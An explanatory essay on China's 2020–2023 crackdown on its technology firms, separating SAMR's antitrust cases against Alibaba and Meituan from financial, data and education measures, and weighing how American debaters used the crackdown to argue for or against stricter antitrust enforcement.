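# China's crackdown on its technology companies and how Americans argue from it about antitrust

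## What Beijing did from 2020 to 2023, and which part of it was antitrust

From November 2020 to July 2023, the Chinese government repeatedly acted against the country's largest technology companies. Regulators stopped the finance company Ant Group from selling its shares to the public, fined the online retailer Alibaba and the food-delivery firm Meituan, had the ride-hailing app Didi removed from app stores, and rewrote the rules for private tutoring and children's video games. News coverage calls this the crackdown. During the same years, Americans were arguing over whether to enforce antitrust law more strictly against Google, Amazon, Apple and Facebook, and both sides cited China as evidence.

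Antitrust, or competition law, is the law against monopolies, abuse of market power and mergers that reduce competition. Some of what Beijing did fits that description, but much of it does not, so any argument from China's crackdown to a conclusion about American antitrust depends on which Chinese actions one counts.

China's antitrust statute, the Anti-Monopoly Law, took effect in August 2008. Most of it would look familiar to an American or European lawyer. It forbids companies from fixing prices or dividing markets among themselves, forbids dominant companies from abusing their position, and requires companies to report large mergers for review. It also forbids government bodies from using their powers to shut out competitors. Three agencies shared enforcement until 2018, when the government moved it to a new agency, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR). SAMR was largely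 absent from the regulation of the big internet firms until the end of 2020, according to The Star's *Antitrust regulator SAMR is now the sheriff of China’s Big Tech*.

Most of those firms are platform companies, which run online services that connect users, sellers or advertisers. Alibaba owns the shopping sites Taobao and Tmall. Its affiliate Ant runs a large lending business and the payment app Alipay, which has about a billion users. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and has major holdings in games and music.

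### The sequence

On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, co-founder of Alibaba and controlling shareholder of Ant, told a conference in Shanghai that China's financial regulators were too preoccupied with risk. Ant was days away from the largest share sale on record, usually estimated at $34 billion to $37 billion. Financial regulators summoned Ma and other Ant executives. In November the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing, and Ant withdrew the Hong Kong half of the sale. The legal scholar Angela Zhang (2022) writes in *Agility Over Stability* that the halt came forty-eight hours before trading was due to start. Many Western news outlets saw the halt as punishment for the speech, though Beijing's motives remain in dispute.

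Later in November, officials called in 27 internet companies and told them to correct monopolistic practices, unfair competition and counterfeiting, according to Lilian Zhang's *A timeline of China's 32-month Big Tech crackdown* in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owned. SAMR also published draft antitrust rules for platforms. The State Council's Anti-Monopoly Commission, which sits above SAMR, issued SAMR's final version, the Platform Guidelines, on 7 February 2021. The guidelines explain how the existing Anti-Monopoly Law applies online. They treat using data about customers to charge them different prices as one possible abuse.

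The law firm Slaughter and May's *Record-breaking Antitrust Fine* (2021) describes three moves that Chinese regulators made within four days in April 2021. On April 10, SAMR announced its fine on Alibaba. On April 12, financial regulators met Ant again and, Fortune (2021) reported, ordered it to overhaul its business and apply to become a financial holding company under the central bank. On April 13, SAMR and other agencies summoned 34 internet companies, gave them a month to fix their conduct, and made each one publish a pledge to obey the law.

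The Cyberspace Administration, which polices data security, opened a review of Didi two days after the company listed in New York, and on 4 July it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. On 10 July SAMR blocked a merger between two game-streaming sites backed by Tencent. On 24 July it ordered Tencent to give up its exclusive music licences. The same day, the government published rules that barred companies tutoring in school subjects from making a profit or raising foreign capital. At the end of August the press and publication regulator limited minors' online gaming to an hour an evening on Fridays, weekends and holidays. SAMR fined Meituan in October.

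The pace then slowed. In June 2022 the legislature amended the Anti-Monopoly Law for the first time, greatly raising the maximum fines and adding language on anticompetitive conduct carried out through technology. In July 2022 the Cyberspace Administration fined Didi. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, and in July 2023 regulators fined Ant nearly $1 billion. Investors and the press widely took that fine as the end of the campaign.

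### Sorting the actions

| Action | Agency | Legal basis | Outcome | Antitrust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Group, 2020–2023 | Financial regulators; Shanghai exchange | Listing rules and financial regulation | Halt to the share sale; restructuring under the central bank; fine of nearly $1 billion | No |
| Alibaba, April 2021 | SAMR | Anti-Monopoly Law, abuse of dominance | 18.228 billion yuan fine; end to forced exclusivity; three years of reports | Yes |
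| Meituan, October 2021 | SAMR | Anti-Monopoly Law, abuse of dominance | 3.442 billion yuan fine; refund of deposits; three years of reports | Yes |
| Huya–DouYu merger, July 2021 | SAMR | Anti-Monopoly Law, merger review | Prohibition | Yes |
| Unreported internet mergers, 98 cases in 2021 | SAMR | Anti-Monopoly Law, duty to report | Small fines; in one case, an end to exclusive music licences | Yes |
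| Didi, 2021–2022 | Cyberspace Administration | Cybersecurity, data-security and privacy laws | Removal from app stores; 8.026 billion yuan fine | No |
| Tutoring, July 2021 | Central government; education ministry | New education rules | Ban on profit and foreign capital in school subjects | No |
| Minors' gaming, August 2021 | Press and publication regulator | New limits on playing time | A few hours a week | No |

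The Ant and Didi cases also raised some competition issues. Slaughter and May note that the regulators' demands on Ant touched on unfair competition in digital payments, and Didi was among the companies that SAMR fined for unreported mergers. But neither Ant's restructuring nor Didi's $1.2 billion fine rested on the Anti-Monopoly Law. The Cyberspace Administration's statement on the fine, in DigiChina's *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case*, cites the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The data review also damaged Didi in ways that no antitrust order damaged any company. China Briefing's *How Did Didi Run Afoul of China’s Cybersecurity Regulators* reports that regulators blocked Didi's planned Hong Kong listing, that its shares fell 44%, and that its shareholders then voted to delist from New York.

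Journalists confused antitrust with other kinds of enforcement from the start. Fortune described forced exclusivity as the issue at Alibaba, Meituan and Ant, but that was true only of Alibaba and Meituan. The Ant and Didi fines were not antitrust penalties, so including them in a total of antitrust fines would overstate it by more than $2 billion.

### The Alibaba decision, step by step

The practice at issue was forced exclusivity, which Chinese merchants call "choose one of two". Alibaba told merchants with shops on Tmall not to open shops on competing sites, or not to join those sites' sales promotions. SAMR found that from 2015 on, Alibaba backed these demands with rewards and punishments and used data and algorithms to enforce them. It could do this because it decided where merchants appeared in search results and could track their performance on other sites.

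SAMR opened the case on 24 December 2020, after tip-offs. It first had to define the market, because dominance is judged within a particular market. Alibaba argued for a narrow definition that covered businesses selling to consumers but not individuals selling to consumers, the trade through which Taobao grew. SAMR rejected this over sixteen paragraphs, by the count in Pekingnology's *Beijing's anti-monopoly findings on Alibaba*. It reasoned that a platform provides both kinds of seller with much the same thing (a shopfront, a way to find buyers, a way to close the sale) and can turn one kind of site into the other by changing its rules. It therefore defined the market as all online retail platform services in China.

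Next came dominance. Under Article 19 of the law, an authority may presume it when a company holds half the market. SAMR measured Alibaba's share in two ways:

| Measure | 2015 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the ten main platforms' service revenue | 86.07% | 71.17% |
| Share of the value of all goods sold online | 76.21% | 61.83% |

Pekingnology points out that both shares were falling, as was the standard index of market concentration, which suggests that competitors were making progress despite the exclusivity demands. The decline does not help Alibaba legally, since even the lowest figure is well above half. SAMR also cited evidence other than market share: Alibaba dictated commission rates through standard contracts, 98% of its shoppers came back from one year to the next, and merchants who left could not take their customers or sales history with them.

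The third step was to establish abuse. Article 17 forbids a dominant company to make its trading partners deal only with it "without justifiable reasons", in the law firm CMS's translation, and SAMR found no such reason. According to CMS's *SAMR Imposed Record Fine on Alibaba for Abuse of Dominant Position* (2021), SAMR concluded that the practice locked merchants in, restricted competition, and harmed both merchants and consumers. This route to a penalty was harder than some others because it required SAMR to define a market, which is slow and open to dispute. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2021) suggests that SAMR took it because Article 17 carries the heaviest fine, up to 10% of annual sales.

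SAMR fined Alibaba 18.228 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), or 4% of its 2019 sales within China of 455.712 billion yuan. The fine was three times the previous Chinese record, which the American chipmaker Qualcomm had paid in 2015. But it was a smaller share of sales than the 8% Qualcomm had paid or the 7% paid by the packaging company Tetra Pak, and the legal maximum for Alibaba was more than 45 billion yuan. Slaughter and May attributed the leniency to cooperation. The case took under four months, compared with fifteen for Qualcomm. Alibaba also waived its rights to argue its defence and to have a hearing, so SAMR's detailed account of the facts was never challenged at one.

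The last part was rectification, the Chinese term for a period in which a penalised company changes its conduct and reports to the regulator. Alongside the fine, SAMR sent Alibaba an "administrative guidance letter" with sixteen demands, the first such letter it had published in an antitrust case. Some demands followed from the offence, such as an end to using platform rules or algorithms to restrict competition. Others went well beyond it, requiring Alibaba to charge merchants fair fees, protect personal data, make public its reasons for demoting a seller in search results, and open its services to work with those of other platforms. Alibaba had to submit a plan by 30 April, then a compliance report by the end of each year for three years.

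Wolters Kluwer's *China’s antitrust penalty for Alibaba* reports that on the Monday after the record fine, Alibaba's managers told investors they expected no material effect from either the fine or the end of exclusivity. Companies tend to reassure investors after such a fine. But TechNode's *What is forced exclusivity and why did it get Alibaba fined* (2021) adds that the managers promised to spend billions on lowering merchants' costs, so they evidently expected to have to work harder to keep merchants.

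### Meituan and the unreported mergers

The Meituan case was very similar. SAMR found that the company had been dominant in online food delivery since 2018 and had pushed restaurants into exclusive contracts by charging them different rates and delaying their listing on its app. It fined Meituan 3.442 billion yuan, or 3% of its 2020 domestic sales, and ordered it to return 1.289 billion yuan in deposits taken from merchants under the exclusive contracts. According to Caixin's *China fines Meituan $533 million to end antitrust probe* (2021), SAMR also told Meituan to improve its commission system and protect its delivery drivers' rights, and required compliance reports for three years.

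SAMR's merger cases were far more numerous but brought only small fines. Internet firms had for years bought companies and stakes without reporting the deals. Many of the stakes were below 50% but carried vetoes over major decisions, which can amount to control under Chinese law. In 2021 SAMR penalised 107 unreported deals, 98 of them by internet companies, including Tencent, Alibaba, Meituan, Didi, JD.com, Baidu and ByteDance. The fines for all 107 totalled 72.35 million yuan, about $11 million, which was the most the law allowed. According to The China Project's *China’s monopoly buster took on Alibaba, Tencent, and Meituan last year* (2022), the law capped fines for this offence at 500,000 yuan, and a draft amendment proposed raising the cap to 10% of annual sales.

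In two of the merger cases, SAMR went further than a fine. Tencent had bought 61.64% of China Music Group in 2016 without reporting it. SAMR fined Tencent the usual 500,000 yuan, but also gave it thirty days to end its exclusive licences with record companies, with exceptions for independent musicians and newly released songs. In the other case, SAMR blocked a merger of the streaming sites Huya and DouYu, the first time China had blocked a merger of platform companies. Tencent already owned popular games, and the merger would have strengthened its hold on the sites where people watch others play them. It could then have denied its games to competing streaming sites and denied airtime to competing games. Tencent offered commitments, but SAMR judged them inadequate.

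### Two decisions, most of the money

SAMR took the second name State Anti-Monopoly Bureau in 2021. That year it closed 175 cases and imposed 23.592 billion yuan in fines and confiscations, according to its annual report on antitrust enforcement, *中国反垄断执法年度报告（2021）*. The 2020 figure was 450 million yuan, according to Jiaxing Li's *Alibaba, Meituan paid the bulk of China’s US$3 billion antitrust fines*, so penalties grew about 52-fold.

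Nearly all of that growth came from fines on two companies. Alibaba's fine was 77% of the 2021 total, and Alibaba's and Meituan's together were 92%. Caixin's *Chinese Trust Busters Impose $3.53 Billion of Penalties in 2021* (2022) puts the fines on all internet and platform companies at 21.74 billion yuan. Internet companies other than Alibaba and Meituan were fined about 70 million of that combined. SAMR's figures include only one other abuse-of-dominance case against a platform. Shanghai's market regulator fined Sherpa's, an English-language food-delivery service in the city, 1.17 million yuan, also for forced exclusivity.

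Enforcement also rose outside the internet sector, though the fines were smaller. Without the fines on Alibaba and Meituan, the 2021 total would have been about 1.9 billion yuan, still about four times the 2020 figure. Much of that came from conventional cases: 764 million yuan from Yangtze River Pharmaceutical for fixing the resale prices of its drugs, 295 million from a maker of plugs and sockets for the same offence, and 286 million from a concrete cartel in the town of Fengcheng.

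Measured by fines, the antitrust side of the crackdown in 2021 consisted of two decisions about one practice, forced exclusivity. SAMR reported that the practice had "basically stopped" on Chinese platforms by the end of the year, though the regulator was assessing its own work. If that is even roughly true, it is a bigger result than the fines, because merchants could then sell wherever they liked.

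SAMR did not order any company to sell or split off a business in its platform decisions. The China Project's *Alibaba fined $2.8 billion in landmark antitrust case* called the Alibaba penalty "more symbolic than substantive", and pointed out that the company kept its logistics, groceries, entertainment and travel booking along with its shops. Tencent lost its exclusive music contracts but kept its music company. Ant had to reorganise more deeply than any other firm, but the orders came from the financial regulators.

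## The argument that China restrains its own giants, so America can too

Before the crackdown, American technology executives often cited China as a reason to leave their companies alone. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, made this argument in a July 2018 interview with the news site Recode (*MZ Interview with Kara Swisher*, 2018). He said that if Americans decided to "clip the wings" of their own companies, others were ready to take over the work, and that those others "don't share the values that we have".

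The best-known version of the claim that China will not break up its technology companies came from Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, in May 2019. Asked whether Facebook was preparing for an antitrust battle, she said that people from both parties, in private meetings in Washington, were worried about the power of Chinese technology companies as well as American ones, and about the "realization that those companies are not going to be broken up" (CNBC, 2019). Critics have quoted this as her own prediction, but in the transcript she attributes it to the people she met. Her own argument against splitting Facebook was that it would do nothing for privacy, election security or harmful content.

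Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Beijing leaves its technology giants unrestrained, or helps them.
2. If Washington restrains only American giants, Chinese companies gain ground on them.
3. That loss would outweigh whatever Americans gain from more competition at home.
4. So Washington should hold back.

Neither executive stated the premise about gains at home, but the conclusion depends on it, because a country might accept losing some ground to Chinese companies in return for lower prices or more start-ups.

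Within days of Sandberg's interview, the columnist Rob Cox objected that countries that reasoned this way would be letting the Chinese Communist Party shape their competition rules. But he had little evidence against the claim that Beijing left its giants alone, and could mention only that Tencent had spun off its music arm and Alibaba its financial arm. The crackdown eighteen months later gave Sandberg's critics far more evidence.

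### The letters of 2021

In June 2021 the House Judiciary Committee approved several antitrust bills that would have made it harder for the largest platforms to buy other companies and kept them from owning businesses that create conflicts of interest. On 15 September twelve former national security officials asked the leaders of the House to wait. The twelve included Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, and two former directors of national intelligence, Dan Coats and John Negroponte.

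The former intelligence officials' letter appeared in Axios' *Ex-intel officials claim antitrust could hurt U.S. in China tech race*. They wrote that China works to "create and support 'national champion' technology companies", large domestic firms that a government favours because it expects them to serve the nation abroad. They argued that bills that broke up American giants but left Huawei, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba untouched could damage innovation that America needs to stay ahead.

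Axios pointed out that the officials did not mention the crackdown. SAMR had already fined three of the four companies the officials named: Alibaba for forced exclusivity, and Tencent and Baidu for unreported mergers. Matt Stoller, an antitrust expert and former Senate adviser, answered the officials in a New York Post story, *Ex-national security officials funded by big tech*, saying they were "not acknowledging that China is breaking up their big tech firms".

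The sponsors of the bills answered without using China's example. David Cicilline, the Democrat who chaired the House antitrust subcommittee, told Axios that Facebook and Google had long made the same arguments to avoid regulation. He said that weak competition had caused a "very dangerous" decline in innovation, which itself threatened national security. A spokesperson for Ken Buck, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google were hurting competition and that the bills would increase it. Both men disputed the premise that restraint at home helps Chinese companies.

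Politico found that all twelve signatories had financial ties to major technology companies, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The Post reported that Coats advised a law firm that had worked for Google, and that Sue Gordon consulted for a think tank whose funders include Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. Frances Townsend sat on an advisory board at American Edge, a Facebook-funded group that fights regulation of the industry. Those ties are a good reason to check the officials' argument, but they aren't evidence that any particular premise is false.

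On 12 October the American Economic Liberties Project (2021), which campaigns against monopolies, wrote to the same House leaders with Public Citizen, Demand Progress, the Center for Digital Democracy and the Revolving Door Project. The groups did not argue from the crackdown either, and their account of China is hard to reconcile with Stoller's reply. They wrote that China "will always be able to structure monopolies" with more than a billion customers built in, and that the state will direct those companies' research and help them undercut foreign firms. They concluded that America can't win a contest of size and state direction, and should rely on open markets in which newcomers can beat incumbents. Their example was the Chinese-owned app TikTok, which they said exists only because Facebook used its power to kill Vine, an earlier American video app, and then failed to fill the gap.

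The groups had conceded that Beijing backs its giants, and their opponents used the concession against them. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that opposed the bills, quoted the passage back at them in its *Open Letter to Speaker Pelosi and Minority Leader McCarthy* (2022). ITIF argued that state support for Chinese monopolies was no reason to weaken the American firms that compete with them. The letter wrote only of "Chinese state-supported monopolies", although five months earlier ITIF's *Techno-Authoritarian China Shouldn’t Be an Inspiration for U.S. Antitrust Techlash* (2021) had described "China's recent antitrust crackdown against its own companies".

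Both sides also argued from American antitrust history, a dispute that Beijing's treatment of Alibaba cannot settle. ITIF's open letter blamed antitrust action against RCA and Xerox for Japan's dominance in televisions and copiers, and action against AT&T for the rise of European telecoms giants. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, drew the opposite lesson from AT&T. It said that AT&T's lobbyists had persuaded the Defense Department forty years earlier that a telephone monopoly was essential to national security, and that the technology companies were now copying the tactic.

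### Two claims about what the crackdown proves

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, made Stoller's point five months before Stoller did. In *The Chinese government embraces tech industry competition*, which he wrote for Brookings soon after the Alibaba fine, Wheeler quoted Sandberg and said her argument "just ran out of gas". *Intelligence Officials Express Concern Over Big Tech Breakup*, from the publishers' trade group News Media Alliance, later set his reasoning against the officials' letter.

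Wheeler argued that the crackdown disproves the premise that Beijing leaves its giants unrestrained. He also made the much stronger claim that Beijing acted because it had seen that competition drives innovation. He wrote that China had embraced "the benefits of good old-fashioned American competition", and he urged American policymakers to take note that Beijing now saw competition and access to data as sources of innovation.

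The weaker claim rests only on the record of what regulators did, and it seriously undercuts the executives' argument. If antitrust enforcement handicaps a country's technology companies, then Beijing handicapped Alibaba and Meituan, and America would not be alone in holding its companies back. If enforcement is no handicap, then it does not hurt America in its contest with China. Either way, the argument for holding back on enforcement fails, as long as the restraint is about equally severe in the two countries.

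Stoller overreached on that last condition. SAMR's platform decisions broke up no company, and financial regulators reorganised Ant. There were also reports in March 2021 that the government was ordering Alibaba to sell its media holdings because officials worried about its influence on public opinion, which is not a competition concern. SAMR's campaign was therefore consistent with Sandberg's sentence about break-ups, taken literally, but it contradicted the broader premise that Beijing would not restrain its giants at all.

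One part of the House package would have tightened control of acquisitions, and SAMR's veto of the Huya–DouYu merger is a Chinese parallel. Another part could have barred Amazon from selling AmazonBasics products on its site. SAMR did nothing comparable to Alibaba, so an American who favours forced separation can't say that Beijing has already done it.

The stronger claim depends on what Beijing believed, and Wheeler had little evidence of that. He quoted a commentary in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, published one minute after the Alibaba fine was announced, that called monopoly "the great enemy of the market economy". The commentary shows how the party wanted people to see the fine. Wheeler also pointed to efforts to open up the data that large companies hoard, but he described them as a kind of nationalisation that would serve the surveillance state, and advised Americans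 not to copy them.

In a second essay that year, Brookings' *China’s new regulation of platforms*, he conceded that the new policies were "an exercise of raw autocratic power", apparently meant in part to protect that power from the platforms and their leaders. He still maintained that China had recognised the value of reining in monopolies. (Facebook and Google were donors to Brookings, according to a note under the essay, so Wheeler was arguing against the interests of two of his institution's funders.)

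### What Lina Khan said

Lina Khan is the most prominent American accused of taking China as a model. She chaired the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, from 2021 to 2025. Two of her critics, Ryan Yonk and Ethan Yang of the American Institute for Economic Research, wrote in the Washington Examiner in 2023 that she seemed "to have found inspiration in China's crackdown" and had used it to justify her own policies. Their evidence in the article, *US antitrust enforcers should heed China's tech crackdown*, was her 2022 remark that the outcome of China's campaign was uncertain but would "be interesting to see".

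Khan discussed China in an interview with Andrew Ross Sorkin and Kara Swisher that CNBC streamed on 19 January 2022. TechLife's *Silicon Valley giant's "most feared woman" decided to respond to everything* gives a much longer account. It is an English translation of a Chinese transcript, so it does not preserve her exact words, but the order of questions and answers is clear enough. Khan said that other jurisdictions had become stricter over the past decade, Europe first, and that China's actions over the past year suggested it would enforce its Anti-Monopoly Law vigorously. She said people had expected other countries to look away, but they had not. Her interviewers asked whether American companies could still argue that they must be large to keep Chinese companies from taking their markets. She agreed that the crackdown weakened that argument.

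Then they asked why China had done it. Khan said she did not know, but offered the general thought that governments throughout history have recognised that unchecked monopolies can come to rival the state. So she made the weaker of Wheeler's claims, though she had a clear chance to make the stronger one, and no one in the exchange treated Beijing as a model.

Lina Khan based her positive case for antitrust enforcement on American history. In September 2024 Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, told her that China didn't seem to have a problem with national champions. The Alibaba fine was an obvious counterexample, but according to the Council's transcript, *A Conversation With Lina Khan*, she answered instead that incumbents are good at incremental improvement while breakthroughs have come from outsiders and start-ups. Earlier, she had credited the lawsuits against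 IBM, AT&T and Microsoft with "unlocking incredible waves of innovation". If she is right about that history, America should enforce its antitrust law whether or not Beijing enforces its own.

### Why Beijing acted, and when it matters

Most critics of the comparison with China focus on motive. In March 2021, a month before the Alibaba fine, Human Rights Watch published *China's Big Tech Crackdown is Not a Model for the U.S.*, which concluded that Beijing's aim was political control. It quoted Xu Lin, a senior propaganda official, on the need to guard against "risks of capital manipulating public opinion", and noted that companies have no independent courts to turn to. But it acknowledged that the stated purpose of protecting consumers was "not entirely a facade", since China was drafting a privacy law with many provisions modelled on Europe's.

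Reason magazine made a similar objection that summer in *China's Big Tech Crackdown Shouldn't Be Cheered by Antitrust Fans*. Dan Ikenson, a trade economist, told the magazine that American enforcers at least claim to act for consumers, whereas Beijing may want to show companies "who's really in charge".

If all of this is true, it seriously weakens Wheeler's stronger claim, because a government that fines companies to keep them obedient has shown nothing about competition and innovation. His weaker claim still stands and is, if anything, better supported. Human Rights Watch wrote that Beijing wanted to ensure that "no private company will grow too large", and a government with that aim does restrain its giants.

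ITIF later argued, in *Why Is the FTC Working With Temu While China Advances in AI?* (2025), that China had never really cracked down on its technology companies, and that Alibaba suffered because Jack Ma had defied the party leadership. The timing fits, since SAMR opened its Alibaba case exactly two months after Ma's speech in Shanghai. But the speech can't explain why SAMR fined Meituan for the same practice, or why it penalised 98 mergers by internet companies in one year. Even if China chose Alibaba for political reasons, it could still have good evidence against the company, and SAMR's evidence of forced exclusivity went back to 2015. ITIF's "never" holds only if restraint has to be motivated by a company's size to count, a condition the executives' argument didn't include.

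Zhang thinks that the focus on Ma and control misses how Chinese regulation works. In a paper dated July 2021, she argues that China is exceptional in how it regulates technology companies, not in why, since America and Europe were moving against their own giants at the same time. In her account, China's leaders hold enormous power but have little time or expertise, and they leave the details to regulators. While the leadership is promoting innovation, regulators are reluctant to act, companies lobby to keep it that way, and censorship muffles public complaints, so problems build up without the leadership's knowledge. When they grow into a crisis, the leadership steps in and every agency rushes to show vigour, with no strong courts to hold it back. Zhang compares this to "bang-bang control", an engineering term for a controller that switches abruptly between two settings, as a simple thermostat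 does.

If Zhang is right, the weaker claim is true only at certain times. Sandberg's listeners in Washington were roughly right in 2019, when SAMR was leaving the internet giants alone, and wrong by April 2021. Zhang expected the swings to continue, so a reply to the executives that relies on Chinese enforcement could become weaker whenever Beijing relaxes. Her account gives the stronger claim some support, because she credits Chinese regulators with concerns much like those of regulators elsewhere. But if China's leaders ignored the problem for years and then reacted to a crisis, their crackdown was not a considered judgment about how innovation works.

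In *Why is China smashing its tech industry?* (Noahpinion, 2021), the economics writer Noah Smith offered another explanation. He noticed that Beijing was hitting consumer internet companies while it poured money into semiconductors, kept spending on AI and continued to back Huawei. Smith drew on the analyst Dan Wang, who had reported that China's leaders now valued "hard tech" above apps and online services. He guessed that they wanted engineers and capital to move into industries that add to national power, but acknowledged that outsiders could not even tell who was ordering the actions. He also observed that Pony Ma, the far more deferential head of Tencent, had lost even more money than Jack Ma, which counts against the theory that the crackdown was revenge on Jack Ma.

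Wheeler's second essay relied on much the same distinction. He argued that China had separated "consumer tech" from the "deep tech" that national security needs, and had seen that it could discipline the first without harming the second. But Smith's version weakens the stronger claim, because on his reading Beijing was trying to shrink a sector rather than open it to competition. Smith pointed to signs that China was also reducing venture funding, and remarked, "If you want more competition you don't squash new entrants!" Zhang also connected antitrust to industrial policy in a June 2022 essay, *How Antitrust Facilitates China’s Goal to Achieve Technological Self-Sufficiency*.

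On Smith's reading, Beijing restrained some giants and kept backing others, which also narrows the weaker claim. The comparison still works fairly well for the House bills, which concerned Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, because Alibaba and Tencent are closer counterparts to those companies than Huawei is. But the American companies do both kinds of work. ITIF's open letter put the combined research spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft at $128 billion in 2020, and noted that they build much of the computing infrastructure that AI research requires. Wheeler had written that the companies' self-driving cars and new algorithms "may have a tangential impact on national security". That now looks like a misjudgement, since by 2024 Froman was describing the American side of the AI race as run mostly by the big platform companies, and Khan did not disagree.

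In *Learning From China's Techlash* (2021), Matt Perault, a technology policy researcher, thought that Beijing had in effect carried out the House Democrats' programme, and that Americans should study the results "no matter the impetus". He reasoned that an order to let users move their data between services might help new companies in America if it helps them in China, and that if it leads to privacy breaches, Congress should know before it votes. He accepted that the two political systems differ enormously, but thought this mattered less for technical rules than for speech or surveillance.

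That is a sounder way to learn from China than guessing what Xi Jinping believes about innovation. Motive still matters, though, because it affects some of the results. A merchant who is free to sell on a second site benefits whatever the regulator's reasons were, but an investor deciding whether to fund a Chinese start-up has to guess what the government will do next, and that depends a great deal on why it acted last time.

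## The argument that the crackdown shows what hard antitrust costs

Ryan Yonk and Ethan Yang, the critics who accused Lina Khan of taking inspiration from China, cared less about why Beijing acted than about what happened next. Their 2023 article in the Washington Examiner called the crackdown a "disastrous antitrust experiment" and urged America to learn from it. Their reasoning has five steps:

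1. In 2021 China began aggressive antitrust enforcement against Alibaba, Meituan and Didi.
2. Investors then pulled money out of China, share prices plunged, and youth unemployment passed 19% as technology companies cut staff.
3. The enforcement caused these harms.
4. Beijing saw the damage and tried to undo it.
5. The economic lesson is "universal", so harder antitrust would hurt America too.

The argument is partly right. SAMR did punish Alibaba and Meituan harshly (Didi's large fine was for breaking data laws), and Beijing did relent. But it is doubtful that antitrust caused the harms, or that it would do the same in America. The Economist's *Xi Jinping’s assault on tech will change China’s trajectory* counted over 50 regulatory actions in 2021, on everything "from antitrust abuses to data violations", and estimated investors' losses at around $1 trillion. China was also going through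 a pandemic and a property slump.

### Jobs

Youth unemployment is the weakest part of the case. Nearly one in five young people in China's cities was out of work in July 2022, the highest rate since the series began in 2018. Caixin Global's *Why Is China's Youth Unemployment So High?* (2022) blamed Covid lockdowns, which had closed millions of firms, as well as clampdowns on technology, property and private tutoring. The lockdowns alone did great damage. More than 200,000 small and medium-sized firms closed in Shanghai in 2022, compared with about 50,000 in 2018, according to *Youth unemployment in China hits record-high levels* (2023) from OSW, a Warsaw research institute. OSW also described a longer-running mismatch between the jobs on offer and those graduates wanted.

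Regulation played a part. OSW noted that the government had tightened its rules on the very sectors that created attractive white-collar jobs. Asia Society's *The 19 Percent* adds that many companies hired less because they could not tell whether Beijing would reverse its policies or press on. But none of these accounts separates the effects of SAMR's antitrust cases from those of other regulation.

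*The Economic Toll of China's Tutoring Ban* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses online job advertisements to compare cities that had many school-age children, and so more tutoring to lose, with cities that had fewer. It roughly estimates that the ban eliminated more than three million job openings in four months. SAMR's decisions against Alibaba and Meituan closed no businesses, so they seem unlikely to have eliminated jobs on anything like that scale.

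Youth unemployment has also remained high since the crackdown. It reached 18.9% in August 2026, according to Cheng's *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (2026), and was still 17.2% in October, according to TMTPost's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026). China's statisticians now exclude students, so these rates are not strictly comparable with the 2022 rate. Still, a rate this high five years after the Alibaba fine fits OSW's structural explanation better than Yonk and Yang's.

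### Share prices

The argument is much stronger for share prices, because antitrust announcements have exact dates. When SAMR published its draft platform rules in November 2020, Tencent, Alibaba, JD.com and Meituan lost a combined $260 billion in market value in two days, Fortune (2020) reported. When SAMR opened its Alibaba case that December, the same four lost nearly $200 billion in two trading sessions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Alibaba antitrust probe causes concern on what's next for Chinese tech* (2020).

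Economists refine such figures with an event study. They estimate how a share would have moved given the market as a whole, then treat the remainder, the "abnormal return", as the effect of the news. Khoo, Lai and Tian (2025), in *The Alibaba Antitrust Saga*, found abnormal returns on Alibaba's Hong Kong shares of between −9% and −18% when the investigation began. When SAMR announced the record fine, the shares rose by as much as 7%. In Europe and America, fines usually push a company's shares down. Khoo and colleagues think that investors had feared something far worse, since Chinese law says little about how the regulator should set a penalty. (Financial regulators met Ant on the first trading day after the fine, so relief about Ant may account for some of the rise.)

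Over the whole investigation, Alibaba's shares did 17% to 25% worse than expected. The fine equalled only 1.8% of that loss in value, which implies a loss of about $150 billion. Khoo and colleagues also used a "synthetic Alibaba", built from similar companies, to estimate that the case cut Alibaba's gross profit margins by 7% to 9%.

So antitrust did hurt Alibaba's shareholders. But it was supposed to hurt them somewhat, because if a company has been making extra profit by keeping merchants off rival sites, its shares should fall when it has to stop. Khoo and colleagues read the lower margins as a sign that the case may have worked. Researchers have studied the effects on merchants much less. Jiemian News' *E-commerce companies lure popular sellers after antitrust crackdown* reported that sellers could now run promotions on more than one platform during Singles Day, China's largest shopping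 event, and that power had shifted towards them "to some extent".

The share prices of Alibaba's competitors are a better test of whether the harm went beyond lost monopoly profit. If investors had expected only an end to forced exclusivity, JD.com's shares should have risen. *Impact of Antitrust Events on Firm Market Value* (Huang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that competitors' shares did rise when a Chinese investigation began. But Khoo and colleagues found that JD.com's shares fell when China fined Alibaba, and that over the whole investigation the shares did 17% to 20% worse than expected, almost as badly as Alibaba's. Investors apparently thought that JD.com might be next. That supports Yonk and Yang, because fear that spreads to a monopoly's victims is a harm caused by the way China enforced its law.

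Antitrust explains less of the longer slump. Zhao reports in *Regulating big tech in China* that an index of Chinese internet shares fell 52.2% between February 2021 and March 2022, but that period also included Didi's removal from app stores, the tutoring ban and the gaming limits. Sharma (2025), in *Analysing the Impact of China’s Crackdown on Stock Market Performance*, tried to measure the damage with a single marker for everything after November 2020, which does not separate the effects of different kinds of regulation.

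### Start-ups and their investors

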